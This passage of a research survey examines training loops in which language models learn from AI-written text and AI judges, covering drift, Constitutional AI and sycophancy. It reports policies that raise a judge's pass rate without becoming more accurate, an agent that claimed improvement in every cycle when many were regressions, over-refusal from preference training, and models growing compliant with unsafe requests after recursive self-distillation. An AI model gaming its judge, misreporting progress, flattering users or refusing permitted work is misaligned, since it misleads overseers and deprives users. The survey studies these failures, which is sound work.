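Theory also suggests how to reconcile this result with the planted traits. A reset restores the original model's leanings in every round. Regular grammar is plausibly one of those leanings, so each new learner makes the text a little more regular. The original model has no leaning toward a planted trait such as mystical bliss, so each reset works against it. Under this account, reset training protects against biases that enter through the data but not against those that the base model already has. The direction of drift should then depend on the model. In *Recursive Training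 Loops in LLMs* (2025), each round fine-tuned a fresh model, chosen from four small ones, on political tweets. The share of politically neutral tweets increased, perhaps because those models avoid strong political statements.

Gender bias fits this account less well. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies it wrote itself. In one version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, so it wrote about half of the text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies, given three real ones as examples.

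After each round, the model classified held-out human biographies by choosing between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, the researchers measured the difference in the model's accuracy between men and women. The gap score combines these differences across professions.

| Text and weights | Human text only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
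|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed biographies, continual | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed biographies, reset | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, continual | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Whole biographies, reset | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap stayed above its starting value in every round of every run, including the reset runs. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that resetting partly reduces the problem, because in the first version the gap peaked at 18.3 with resetting and 20.4 without it. But the reset score in that version moved by three or four points between neighboring rounds, so a two-point difference in peaks is weak evidence. In the second version, the reset run ended with a larger gap than the run without resetting.

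If the account based on priors is right, a reset chain should drift back toward the original model's behavior. That model's gap was 10.3 before any training on biographies, lower than in any later round. The gap may not have returned to that level because the test measures bias in how the model reads human-written biographies, while the loop passes on bias in how it writes its own, and the two need not match. Within professions, the gaps did widen in stereotypical directions. Under continual training, the model became relatively better at recognizing female nurses and male professors.

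Resetting has drawbacks even where it works. Wang, Cai and colleagues point out that a model retrained from its base can lose what it learned in earlier rounds, and that a provider may no longer have the original data because a license expired or users asked for deletion. They expect continual training to be more practical for many products. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many DPO rounds build on consecutive versions, which would keep some of the benefit of continual training.

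### Selecting the text before training

Two of the studies tested whether choosing among a model's outputs changes how a loop develops. Guo and colleagues compared keeping every passage, keeping a random 70% and keeping the best 70%. Llama 2 13B, a larger model than the one in training, picked the best by scoring each passage on whether a reader could recover its content, whether its claims were consistent and whether it survived being summarized. By round ten, the score for sentence structure was 0.31 with no selection, 0.33 with random selection and 0.48 with quality selection. Random selection kept the same share of passages as quality selection, so the smaller amount of text does not explain the difference.

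Quality selection also reduced the decline in irregular verbs from 43% to 15%, although the scoring criteria didn't mention verbs. Flan-T5-XL, a scorer from another model family, gave nearly the same score for sentence structure. Both scorers stayed fixed and had never trained on the loop's text. The experiment supports using frozen judges with a well-defined task, but it doesn't show what would happen if the policy graded its own passages.

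Wang, Cai and colleagues reduced political slant by generating at least four continuations for each prompt and favoring fluent ones that resembled the original article's next passage. They also took more continuations from the group whose share was shrinking. This was the most effective of the five methods they compared on news and the second most effective on a creative writing task. The method compares continuations with human text, so it would not work in a loop that has run out of human text.

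### Dataset size and the choice of measure

Round size in these studies ranges from 30 documents to 50,000 passages. Small rounds make the chain erratic because each model learns from whatever the previous model's sample happened to contain. If half of a model's documents show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. This could explain why Roe and colleagues saw planted traits rise sharply in a few small runs and hold steady in larger ones, and why the same settings often gave a different outcome with a new random seed.

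When a model already has a bias, using more passages per round slows the drift but doesn't stop it, as iterated learning theory predicts. When Guo and colleagues cut their rounds from 50,000 passages to 5,000, the score for sentence structure peaked in the first or second round instead of the third.

The choice of measure matters as much. In the gender study, three bias scores moved differently over the continual runs on completed biographies. The gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The SoFA score, which measures how strongly the model links groups with stereotypes, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. The CrowS-Pairs score, which measures how often the model finds the stereotyped version of a sentence more likely than a slightly altered one, rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but ended at 55.6%. Proskurina and colleagues describe stereotype preference as generally increasing, but the CrowS-Pairs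 score ended lower than it began.

Rescaling can also make a change look larger. Wang, Cai and colleagues used a score that always fell between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is neutral, to measure whether models preferred non-creative qualities in an answer. They stretched that range before plotting the scores, so a rise that looks large on the plot may be small on the original scale.

A gap between groups can shrink because the model is getting worse. The same researchers trained math models on the models' own solutions and compared accuracy on school exam problems with accuracy on olympiad problems. The gap narrowed over the rounds, but overall accuracy also fell. A model's accuracy on the two groups can become more equal when it fails more of the easy problems.

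Something similar happened in the gender study's continual run on whole biographies, the only run whose gap almost returned to its starting level. Over those five rounds, the run's accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80.1% to 71.7%, and its score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what random guessing would give on four-option questions. The reset run on the same kind of text kept its accuracy on professions, at 81.8%, but also kept the larger gap.

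## Experiments on tasks whose answers can be checked

Language models produced most of the scores in the earlier experiments, and a scoring model can share the training judge's biases. Mathematics and programming allow a stricter test because known answers and test suites measure accuracy without a judge. Researchers can train a policy on the judge's verdicts alone, keep the answer key out of the training loop, and compare the judge's pass rate with true accuracy after each round. If only the pass rate rises, the policy has learned to satisfy the judge.

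### A pass rate that rose without accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran this test on the math word problems of GSM8K. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems and judged them. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%. Zhou measured accuracy by exact match with the known answers, which were not used in judging or training. In five-round runs, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

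A control run used the exact-match check as the training reward and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The inflated pass rates therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts rather than from DPO alone.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, with an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning. The size of the gap depends on accuracy through a simple identity:

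gap = (share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of answers that are right × share of right answers rejected)

If a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts 91% of its wrong answers and rejects 4% of its right ones overstates its accuracy by 72 points. When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap between judged and true accuracy after training was only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that run. A small gap can therefore mean the policy makes few mistakes, even if the judge misses most of them.

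Judges that were not used in training also accepted some of the policy's wrong answers. The table gives the share that each one accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

After training, requiring all three judges to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. Using the three-judge verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge that had no part in the reward from 56% to 85%.

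The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. On a set of 128 problems, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but one that had to write its answer first accepted 1.2%. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% in this test. When Zhou used a version of this check as the reward, hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem, the inflation disappeared, but accuracy stayed flat.

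This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had the judge choose the best of several programs, with no training involved. Committing first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A loop in which one model is both policy and judge, working at the limit of its ability, may be closer to the case of the smaller judge.

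With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in three of five runs, and the other two showed no significant change. In these experiments, the judge that solved problems first was allowed 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge was allowed 256. Some of the advantage of solving first may therefore come from the extra room to reason.

### Three faults in self-generated rewards

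Tan and colleagues compared the reward each answer received with the one an answer key would have given. Noise is the average size of the difference. Coupling is how much the reward depends on the policy's own predictions, as measured by the score described in the first section. Skew is an imbalance between over-rewards, which credit wrong answers, and under-rewards, which deny credit to right ones.

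In the first section's example, a majority vote credited seven wrong answers out of ten and denied credit to two right ones. If we add a second problem on which nine of ten answers are right and the vote assigns all ten rewards correctly, nine of the twenty rewards are incorrect, a noise level of 0.45. Coupling is total because the policy's own votes set every reward. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be misjudged, there would be slightly more under-rewards than over-rewards, because eleven answers are right and nine are wrong. The vote instead produces seven over-rewards and two under-rewards.

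Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on synthetic arithmetic to separate the effects. They started with correct rewards and added controlled amounts of each fault. More noise slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. Over-rewards did more damage than under-rewards at the same noise level. Coupling strengthened whatever the majority favored, which helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

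They also repaired the rewards of an ordinary majority-vote run as it trained. Without repairs, the run finished at 57.6% accuracy. Correcting 10% of the over-rewards raised this to 66.6%, correcting 30% raised it to 75.4%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Correcting every under-reward gave 74.8%. Such a run has more over-rewards than under-rewards, so these results don't compare equal numbers of repairs, but the controlled experiment also suggests that over-rewards do more harm.

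The 96.0% result is surprisingly good, since training with an answer key reached 93.2% on the same test. With every over-reward removed, no answer is rewarded on a problem where the majority is wrong, so the policy learns only from problems where the majority is right. Skipping doubtful labels would therefore lose very little on this task, but it is difficult to identify them without a key.

### What an ensemble of policies recovered

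As a remedy, Tan and colleagues train two or more copies of the policy on different questions, so that they make different mistakes, and pool their answers into one vote. The reward for an answer combines a strict score (1 for matching the majority, 0 otherwise) with the share of pooled answers that agree with it. The strict score counts for more when the ensemble is confident. If the confidence is 0.6, a majority answer with a 60% share earns 0.84 and a minority answer with a 30% share earns 0.12, so a right answer that loses the vote still gets some credit. They also train on fewer of the majority's answers when confidence is low. At the end, they merge the copies into a single model.

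The table gives average accuracy across repeated attempts, except in the last row, which uses one attempt per question. The arithmetic row uses four copies of the policy, and the other rows use two.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Own judge | Majority vote | Best rival without labels | Ensemble | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, competition math | 25.7% | 13.4% | 33.0% | 35.3% | 37.5% | 38.9% |
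| Qwen2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 41.5% | 48.3% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed math | 13.5% | 10.9% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 16.2% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions from many fields | 48.7% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 54.8% | 55.1% | 56.4% |

The paper's main figures, a 6.2% improvement over the best rival and a 3.6% shortfall from training on known answers, are relative changes from the first row, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 points. The rival is the method from *Co-rewarding*, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues designed because rewards based on a single view of a problem often lead training to collapse. On arithmetic, the ensemble still scored 22 points below training on known answers.

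Rewards from the model's own judge gave the worst results in every row, and twice they left the policy worse than before training. Zhou's result suggests that this happens because a majority vote credits only answers that the policy reached in separate attempts, while a judge reads the answer it is grading, which can influence its grade.

Training without labels also reduced the variety of the model's answers, eliminating some correct ones along with the wrong ones. Before training, the arithmetic model solved 89% of the test problems at least once in sixteen attempts. That share fell to 60% after majority-vote training and 76% after ensemble training, although average accuracy rose in both cases. Training on known answers raised the share to 96%.

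On competition math, when the ensemble's combined majority was wrong, about half of the rewards the ensemble used were still incorrect. The accuracy gain from combining the two copies peaked at 4.9 points partway through training and fell to 2.1 by the end.

### Loops that improved accuracy without labels

Majority voting improved the average in every row of that table, and other groups report similar gains. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong majority answers on test problems became correct about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would produce. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, majority-vote training matched training on known answers for two sets of math problems. On a third set, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. A small validation set with known answers was enough to show when to stop training.

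In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Llama model's training reward rose on math problems while its test performance fell, whether it was rewarded for matching the majority vote or for its own confidence. A small Qwen model also collapsed on science questions. Only a Qwen model specialized in math stayed stable under majority voting, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence.

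He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that accuracy rose and then fell under every reward they derived from the model's own outputs. The timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness, and tuning the training did not prevent the fall. Tan and colleagues' ensemble may be an exception because it kept improving as they increased the data from 8,000 to over a million unlabeled samples, though it might also have declined in a longer run.

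Most of the successful loops began with a model whose most common answer was usually right, which put it above the majority-vote tipping point on most problems. The remaining errors were scattered enough to largely cancel out. Stopping in time also matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on small datasets avoided collapse even when every initial majority was wrong. In Tan and colleagues' majority-vote run on competition math, scores had a standard deviation of nearly six points across versions saved close to the best one, compared with about 1.5 points for the ensemble. Without any known answers, a developer has no reliable way to pick the best version.

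### Training the verifier against known answers

Another approach uses known answers to train the judge. *V1* (2026) trains a single model to write programs and to score them. The model is rewarded for writing a program that passes its tests, and for giving a score within 0.2 of the truth, where 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect. Without that cutoff, the model learned to give every program a noncommittal score such as 0.5. When the scoring practice included pairs of incorrect programs, the model could also degrade to writing empty programs, which were easy to score correctly. Known answers therefore don't make joint training safe by themselves, because the model can still change which programs it is trained to score.

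A different weakness of freezing a verifier after training is that it may become unreliable once a policy is optimized against it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), verifiers trained on labeled examples were much better than general-purpose models at classifying a fixed set of answers. During long reinforcement learning runs, however, the reward from some of these verifiers rose sharply and diverged from a reference reward supplied by GPT-4o. The fixed test had not included answers from policies trained to maximize the verifiers' reward.

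Reward models trained only on preferences start out less accurate. *Cooper* (2025), which updates the policy and the reward model together, tested such models on whether a math answer was correct. Without a reference answer, they were right 47% to 52% of the time. A rule-based checker was right 80% of the time, so labels can be wrong even when the answer is known, because the software can misread how the policy wrote its result.

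### Judgments without an answer key

Open-ended tasks can have the same gap, but measuring it requires a stronger reference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria, and used a panel of stronger models as the reference. The weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of its decisions. During training, the reward from this judge rose sharply, while the reward from the panel rose much less and leveled off. A stronger judge with 92% agreement narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The panel isn't ground truth, so neither comparison would reveal errors that the panel shares with both judges.

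*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a pilot study of software agents, compares the two kinds of task more directly. It gave an agent an open-ended goal and measured the results with simulated users that the agent could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles brought no improvement or made the results worse. A strong judge read the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44% of the cycles it accepted were regressions. On a second task, where the work itself showed whether it met the goal, the same judge made no false acceptances. The study covers one agent and did not retrain any weights, so it shows how judging can fail but not how the failure grows over rounds.

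The remedies from mathematics transfer poorly because majority voting and committing to an answer first both depend on deciding whether two answers are the same, and two good replies to the basil question may differ. Zhou leaves for future work an extension to open-ended answers, perhaps one in which the judge commits to its criteria first. Mathematical proofs also often have no final answer to compare. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model asked to write and assess a proof in one step tended to claim that the proof was correct even when a separate verifier disagreed. In response, the developers had that verifier score the self-assessment as well as the proof, so the result depends on the verifier's reliability.

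The exact sizes don't transfer either. The 74-point gap came from a policy that was wrong four times out of five, in a format chosen to produce that many errors, and advice and essays have no comparable error rate. The direction of the risk does carry over, because a judge can come to prefer answers that people would not, and its own scores would not reveal this. Adding math problems to a loop would test the judge's mathematics but would not detect a half-point bonus for long answers to requests for advice.

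## Harmlessness and moral judgments, which have no answer key

Researchers can check a judge's verdicts on math problems against known answers. For questions about harm or morality, the standard is a written principle or people's opinions, which the judge has to interpret. Suppose a user asks whether to tell her sister that the sister's husband is having an affair, and the principle is "choose the less harmful answer". One answer recommends telling her and suggests how, and the other declines to advise the user. A judge that treats any risk of upset as harm will pick the second. A policy trained on such labels declines more often, and its harmlessness score rises. The score doesn't reveal the mistake, because the judge that misread the principle also assigns the score.

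### Constitutional AI

The best-known method for labeling harm with a model comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They used models of up to 52 billion parameters and replaced the labels with a "constitution" of 16 short principles, which they describe as fairly ad hoc.

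In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The researchers then told the model to criticize its answer using a randomly drawn principle and to rewrite it. They repeated these two steps four times for each of 182,831 prompts, and trained a new model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model, usually one trained only to predict text, chose the less harmful answer according to another randomly drawn principle. The label recorded the probability the feedback model gave each option, so a 70/30 judgment stayed 70/30. The researchers fitted a reward model to these AI labels and to 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, then used it to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

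To test whether a model could be trusted with this job, the researchers wrote 438 pairs of answers, each with one they considered more helpful, honest and harmless. Larger models picked the intended answer more often. Step-by-step reasoning improved the larger models' accuracy further, and averaging five samples of reasoning improved it slightly more. The researchers extrapolated that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

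This test measures agreement with the people who wrote it, on cases where they thought one answer was better. A second test used 254 conversations that two people had both rated at the extremes of the harm scale. Good results on such cases are encouraging, but a judge's standard could shift a lot on cases in the middle without affecting either score.

The human standard for harmlessness changed during this work. In an earlier project, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmless answer, which probably favored canned refusals. For the new tests, the researchers told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless but evasive one. Under these instructions, the harmlessness score of a model trained on the older human labels fell late in training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. Whether a judge has drifted can therefore depend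 on the instructions given to the human raters.

Bai and colleagues found that the model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, the model had already replaced advice on shoplifting with a suggestion to try food banks. Its fourth critique was that discussing the law might be too intense for young children, and its fourth revision no longer mentioned that theft is illegal. Across all prompts, harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell. Too much reinforcement learning made policies harsh or led them to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. The researchers noticed this by reading the answers, and rewording the principles seemed to help.

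Constitutional AI did not create a labeling loop, because the finished policy did not label another batch of comparisons. People also supplied all the helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues noted that continually updating the reward model with new AI labels would fully automate the process, but they left this for future work.

### Different readings of one principle

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that telling a model to be "just" gives a developer little basis for predicting what it will do in a new situation. It proposes adding human decisions on concrete cases, from many cultures, to illustrate each principle.

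*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) measures how much models differ in interpreting the same principles. Pairs of different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied to a comparison and, when both thought it did, 72.2% of the time on which answer it favored. Repeated runs of the same model agreed more often, at 87.0% and 80.5% respectively. Replacing the judge between rounds of a training loop can therefore change what a principle means in practice, even if its text stays the same.

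Judges also have default leanings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models disagreed on many rules of a constitution. Without guidance, they often read rules broadly, though this varied by model and rule. Telling the judges how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement. A judge that reads a rule against harm broadly would label more harmless answers as violations, and a policy trained on those labels would become more cautious than the rule's writers intended.

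*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that judges' verdicts under a full set of rules are inconsistent with their verdicts when they apply the same rules one at a time. Changes to the prompts, training and rules reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Constitutional AI's feedback model was given one principle per comparison, so its labels might have differed if it had applied all 16 together.

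A single verdict doesn't show this uncertainty. In a legal example from *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a model stated without qualification that installing a trampoline can count as landscaping, but stated the opposite under other prompts. The next model trained on such a verdict would learn a firm rule from an answer that depended partly on the prompt's wording.

### A replication on a smaller model

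Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the method with Llama 3 8B, a model about a sixth the size of the largest Anthropic used. The model critiqued and revised its own answers, and Zhang trained it on 10,000 of the resulting conversations. GPT-4o then labeled pairs of the model's answers, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these pairs, using DPO instead of a reward model and reinforcement learning.

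Constitutional training cut the success rate of harmful prompts by about 40%, from 71% for a baseline without it to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell by more than 9%, from 6.05 to 5.46. The trained model also sometimes repeated its closing pleasantries over and over, which Zhang calls model collapse.

Zhang concluded that the model had learned to repeat itself from its own revised answers, many of which contained strings of emojis. On this account, small models write too poorly to train on their own output, and self-improvement emerges only in larger models.

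The emojis may well have contributed, but Zhang did not test this by retraining the model on cleaned data. Other possible causes are the switch to DPO, a preference for polite endings in GPT-4o's labels, and a failure to learn when to stop writing. The evidence about model size is also thin, because Zhang trained no larger model. Bai and colleagues don't report this kind of whole-sentence repetition in Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models, but those models did produce boilerplate when over-trained.

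The loss of helpfulness also has more than one possible cause. Zhang suggests the safer model scores lower because it declines some toxic questions, but MT-Bench mostly tests ordinary conversation. The score fell 3% on the first turn and 19% on the second. That pattern fits repetition better than refusals, since the second answer has to follow a first one that may end in a string of goodbyes.

Whatever its cause, this collapse happened in one pass, and no later model learned from the damaged one. The experiment therefore shows how a fault enters a model's training data, but not how it grows over rounds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites the result as a case of synthetic data causing collapse in smaller models, but one run with a known data fault can't support a claim that broad.

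### How a tilt in the labels becomes a larger tilt in behavior

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that preference training increases sycophancy on a prompt if, among the answers the starting policy would write, those that agree with the user have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than those that correct the user. Here *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When the penalty is very strong, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards.

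The reward gap can come only from labels that compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average gap equals the average log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing answer.

Suppose a user writes "I think you can see the Great Wall from the Moon, right?" The starting policy agrees 30% of the time, and labelers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. Agreeing answers therefore get a reward that is higher by the log-odds of that preference, ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If all agreeing answers get the same reward, and all correcting answers do too, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the result for this case and three variations.

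| Agreement before training | Labels favoring agreement | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 39% | 68% | 96% |
| 30% | 55% | 34% | 49% | 76% |
| 30% | 40% | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| 1% | 60% | 1.5% | 5% | 37% |

A 60/40 tilt in the labels can therefore become near-total agreement. The same mechanism reduces sycophancy when labelers prefer corrections. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting policy is confident in its own knowledge, but this protection weakens under heavy training, as the last row shows.

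As in the earlier example of headings, the tilt compounds only under continual training. At β = 1, four rounds of continual training reach 68%, while reset training stays at 39%.

Counting votes can wrongly predict whether training will increase or decrease agreement. Suppose a policy writes five agreeing answers, and labelers prefer four of them to the correction 65% of the time but the fifth, an absurd one, only 5% of the time. Agreement wins 53% of all comparisons, yet its average reward is slightly lower than the correction's, because one strong dislike outweighs four mild preferences. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement. But for any β below about 10, the gains on the four well-liked answers outweigh the loss on the fifth, so agreement rises and a prediction based on average reward would be wrong.

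Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction on real reward models. For each question that contained a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest. This confirms the direction of the effect for a fixed reward model. They did not test the whole chain from biased labels to a trained policy, and the theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

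They see their result as support for feedback based on written rules or on models, because such feedback avoids the biases of human annotators. But the formula applies to any labeler, so an AI judge that picks the agreeing answer 60% of the time creates the same reward gap as a human who does. The theorem also covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks, so a judge that slightly prefers refusals would make refusals more common in the same way.

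Their remedy subtracts a fixed amount (0.41 in the example) from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. It depends on another judge, a detector that can tell when an answer agrees with the user. They warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that a policy may learn to exploit its errors.

### Opinions learned during post-training

Two groups have measured how training after the initial text-prediction stage changes the opinions models express. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points in training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

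Supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances, often early in the run. On immigration, Llama 3 3B became 38 points more neutral when trained on real conversations with a chatbot, and 15 points more supportive when trained on a synthetic dataset. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the two answers in each pair usually took the same stance and differed in style. On climate change, however, support rose by 20 points under a standard reinforcement learning method and by 27 under SimPO, a variant of DPO, although they describe the drift from preference training as minimal.

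They then built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO strongly reinforced the preferred stance when the model already leaned that way, but moved the model only partway toward that stance when it leaned the other way. The effect of the model's earlier leaning resembles that of the prior in iterated learning.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) or both. When training had several stages, usually only the last one used the unbalanced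 mix.

For each trained model, Liu and colleagues counted the answers that matched either group's majority and calculated the first group's share of them. If 70% of the training examples reflect the first group and 85% of the model's matching answers do, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

On questions that the training data covered, all five training sequences amplified the imbalance in the data, always favoring the group with more examples. Amplification was strongest after supervised fine-tuning alone or when DPO came last, and weakest when GRPO came last. When models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly tracked the mix in the data. On questions outside the training data, opinions moved in the same direction but by less, and changed little more once the mix passed about 70/30.

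Part of this amplification could be an artifact of scoring. If 70% of the examples for a question favor one answer, a model that always gives its most likely answer would choose that answer every time, even if it had learned the 70/30 split exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored the full probabilities, and the pattern remained.

These results fit the earlier study, which found less drift but used pairs that rarely differed in opinion. So in a labeling loop, a judge's opinions should matter most on prompts where the policy's answers take different sides.

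Liu and colleagues also trained an already slanted model further on a balanced set. Supervised fine-tuning brought it back to roughly equal agreement with both groups, but DPO barely changed its slant. Removing an extreme slant with DPO required a clear majority of opposing examples.

Their last experiment tests labels that seem unrelated to values. Slanted models answered 5,000 questions from each of three sources, including math word problems, and smaller models were then trained only on those answers. In every combination of teacher, student and source, the students' opinions moved toward their teacher's. A developer who filters opinion questions out of the labeling data may therefore still pass on the labeler's slant.

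None of these models labeled data for another round of training. If one did, its labels would be more lopsided than the ones it learned from, and a 70% majority could approach unanimity within a few rounds. This extrapolates from single rounds of training, and the shift would be slower if the models reasoned before answering.

### Safety after repeated training

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on AI moral labels, used that model to supply the next round's labels, and had people check the results after each round. The closest experiments each leave out part of this process.

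Two methods trained a policy over several rounds with a separate model as the judge. In *IterAlign* (2024), an "oracle" model looked for bad answers, and the policy trained on corrections based on a constitution. Harmlessness rose steadily while helpfulness and honesty fluctuated. In later rounds the oracle found almost nothing to correct, which could mean that the policy had improved or that the oracle could not recognize the remaining faults. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) used a separately trained reward model to compare a policy's answers over three rounds, and the policy's safety win rates rose each time. Neither policy judged its own successors, so these results cannot show whether a judge's standard would drift.

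In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) let each model teach the next, without a judge or preference labels. The initial model refused or safely answered every prompt in a small harmful set. As teacher, the model received these prompts along with a short harmless remark, such as a word of praise. As student, the same model learned to reproduce the teacher's predictions without the remark. The updated model then became the next teacher.

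The models refused fewer unsafe requests as this continued. On a benchmark of 440 such requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rate rose from 31% to as much as 97%, and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to as much as 94%. A remark telling the model not to help did not raise compliance. When a simulated user praised the model's refusals, compliance still rose, to as much as 64%. The effect grew with model size, with compliance falling slightly at 0.6 billion parameters and rising 64 points at 32 billion. Scores on math and instruction-following did not fall much, so a developer who tracked only those would have missed the change. With enough further training, the output became nonsensical or repetitive.

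The researchers' initial hypothesis is that the remark slightly shifts the first few words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that repeated training compounds the shift. The headline numbers are near the worst case because the researchers selected the point in training where compliance peaked on validation prompts, excluding degenerate models. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not produce the effect, although specially selected ones did. Each update used only one answer, so a "round" here is far smaller than a round of preference labeling. Still, the result shows that individually safe training answers do not guarantee a safe model at the end of a chain.

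External checks on other tasks don't prevent this kind of erosion either. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that a coding model became less safe after training on problems it set itself. Its safe rate was 63.5% after reinforcement learning and 52.25% after supervised training on the correct solutions from the same process. The reinforcement learning rewarded working code and the supervised training copied it, but neither objective included safety.

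Errors can also make models too cautious. *Suan* (2026) reports that standard preference training often makes models refuse harmless requests and become less useful, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models trained with correct safety labels. Neither paper measured whether over-refusal grows from round to round. By contrast, Bai and colleagues found that their constitutionally trained models were almost never evasive, after people had reworded principles that encouraged overreaction. A loop without such corrections could move toward compliance or refusal, depending on which its judge slightly but consistently prefers.

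## What happens to minority and ambiguous judgments

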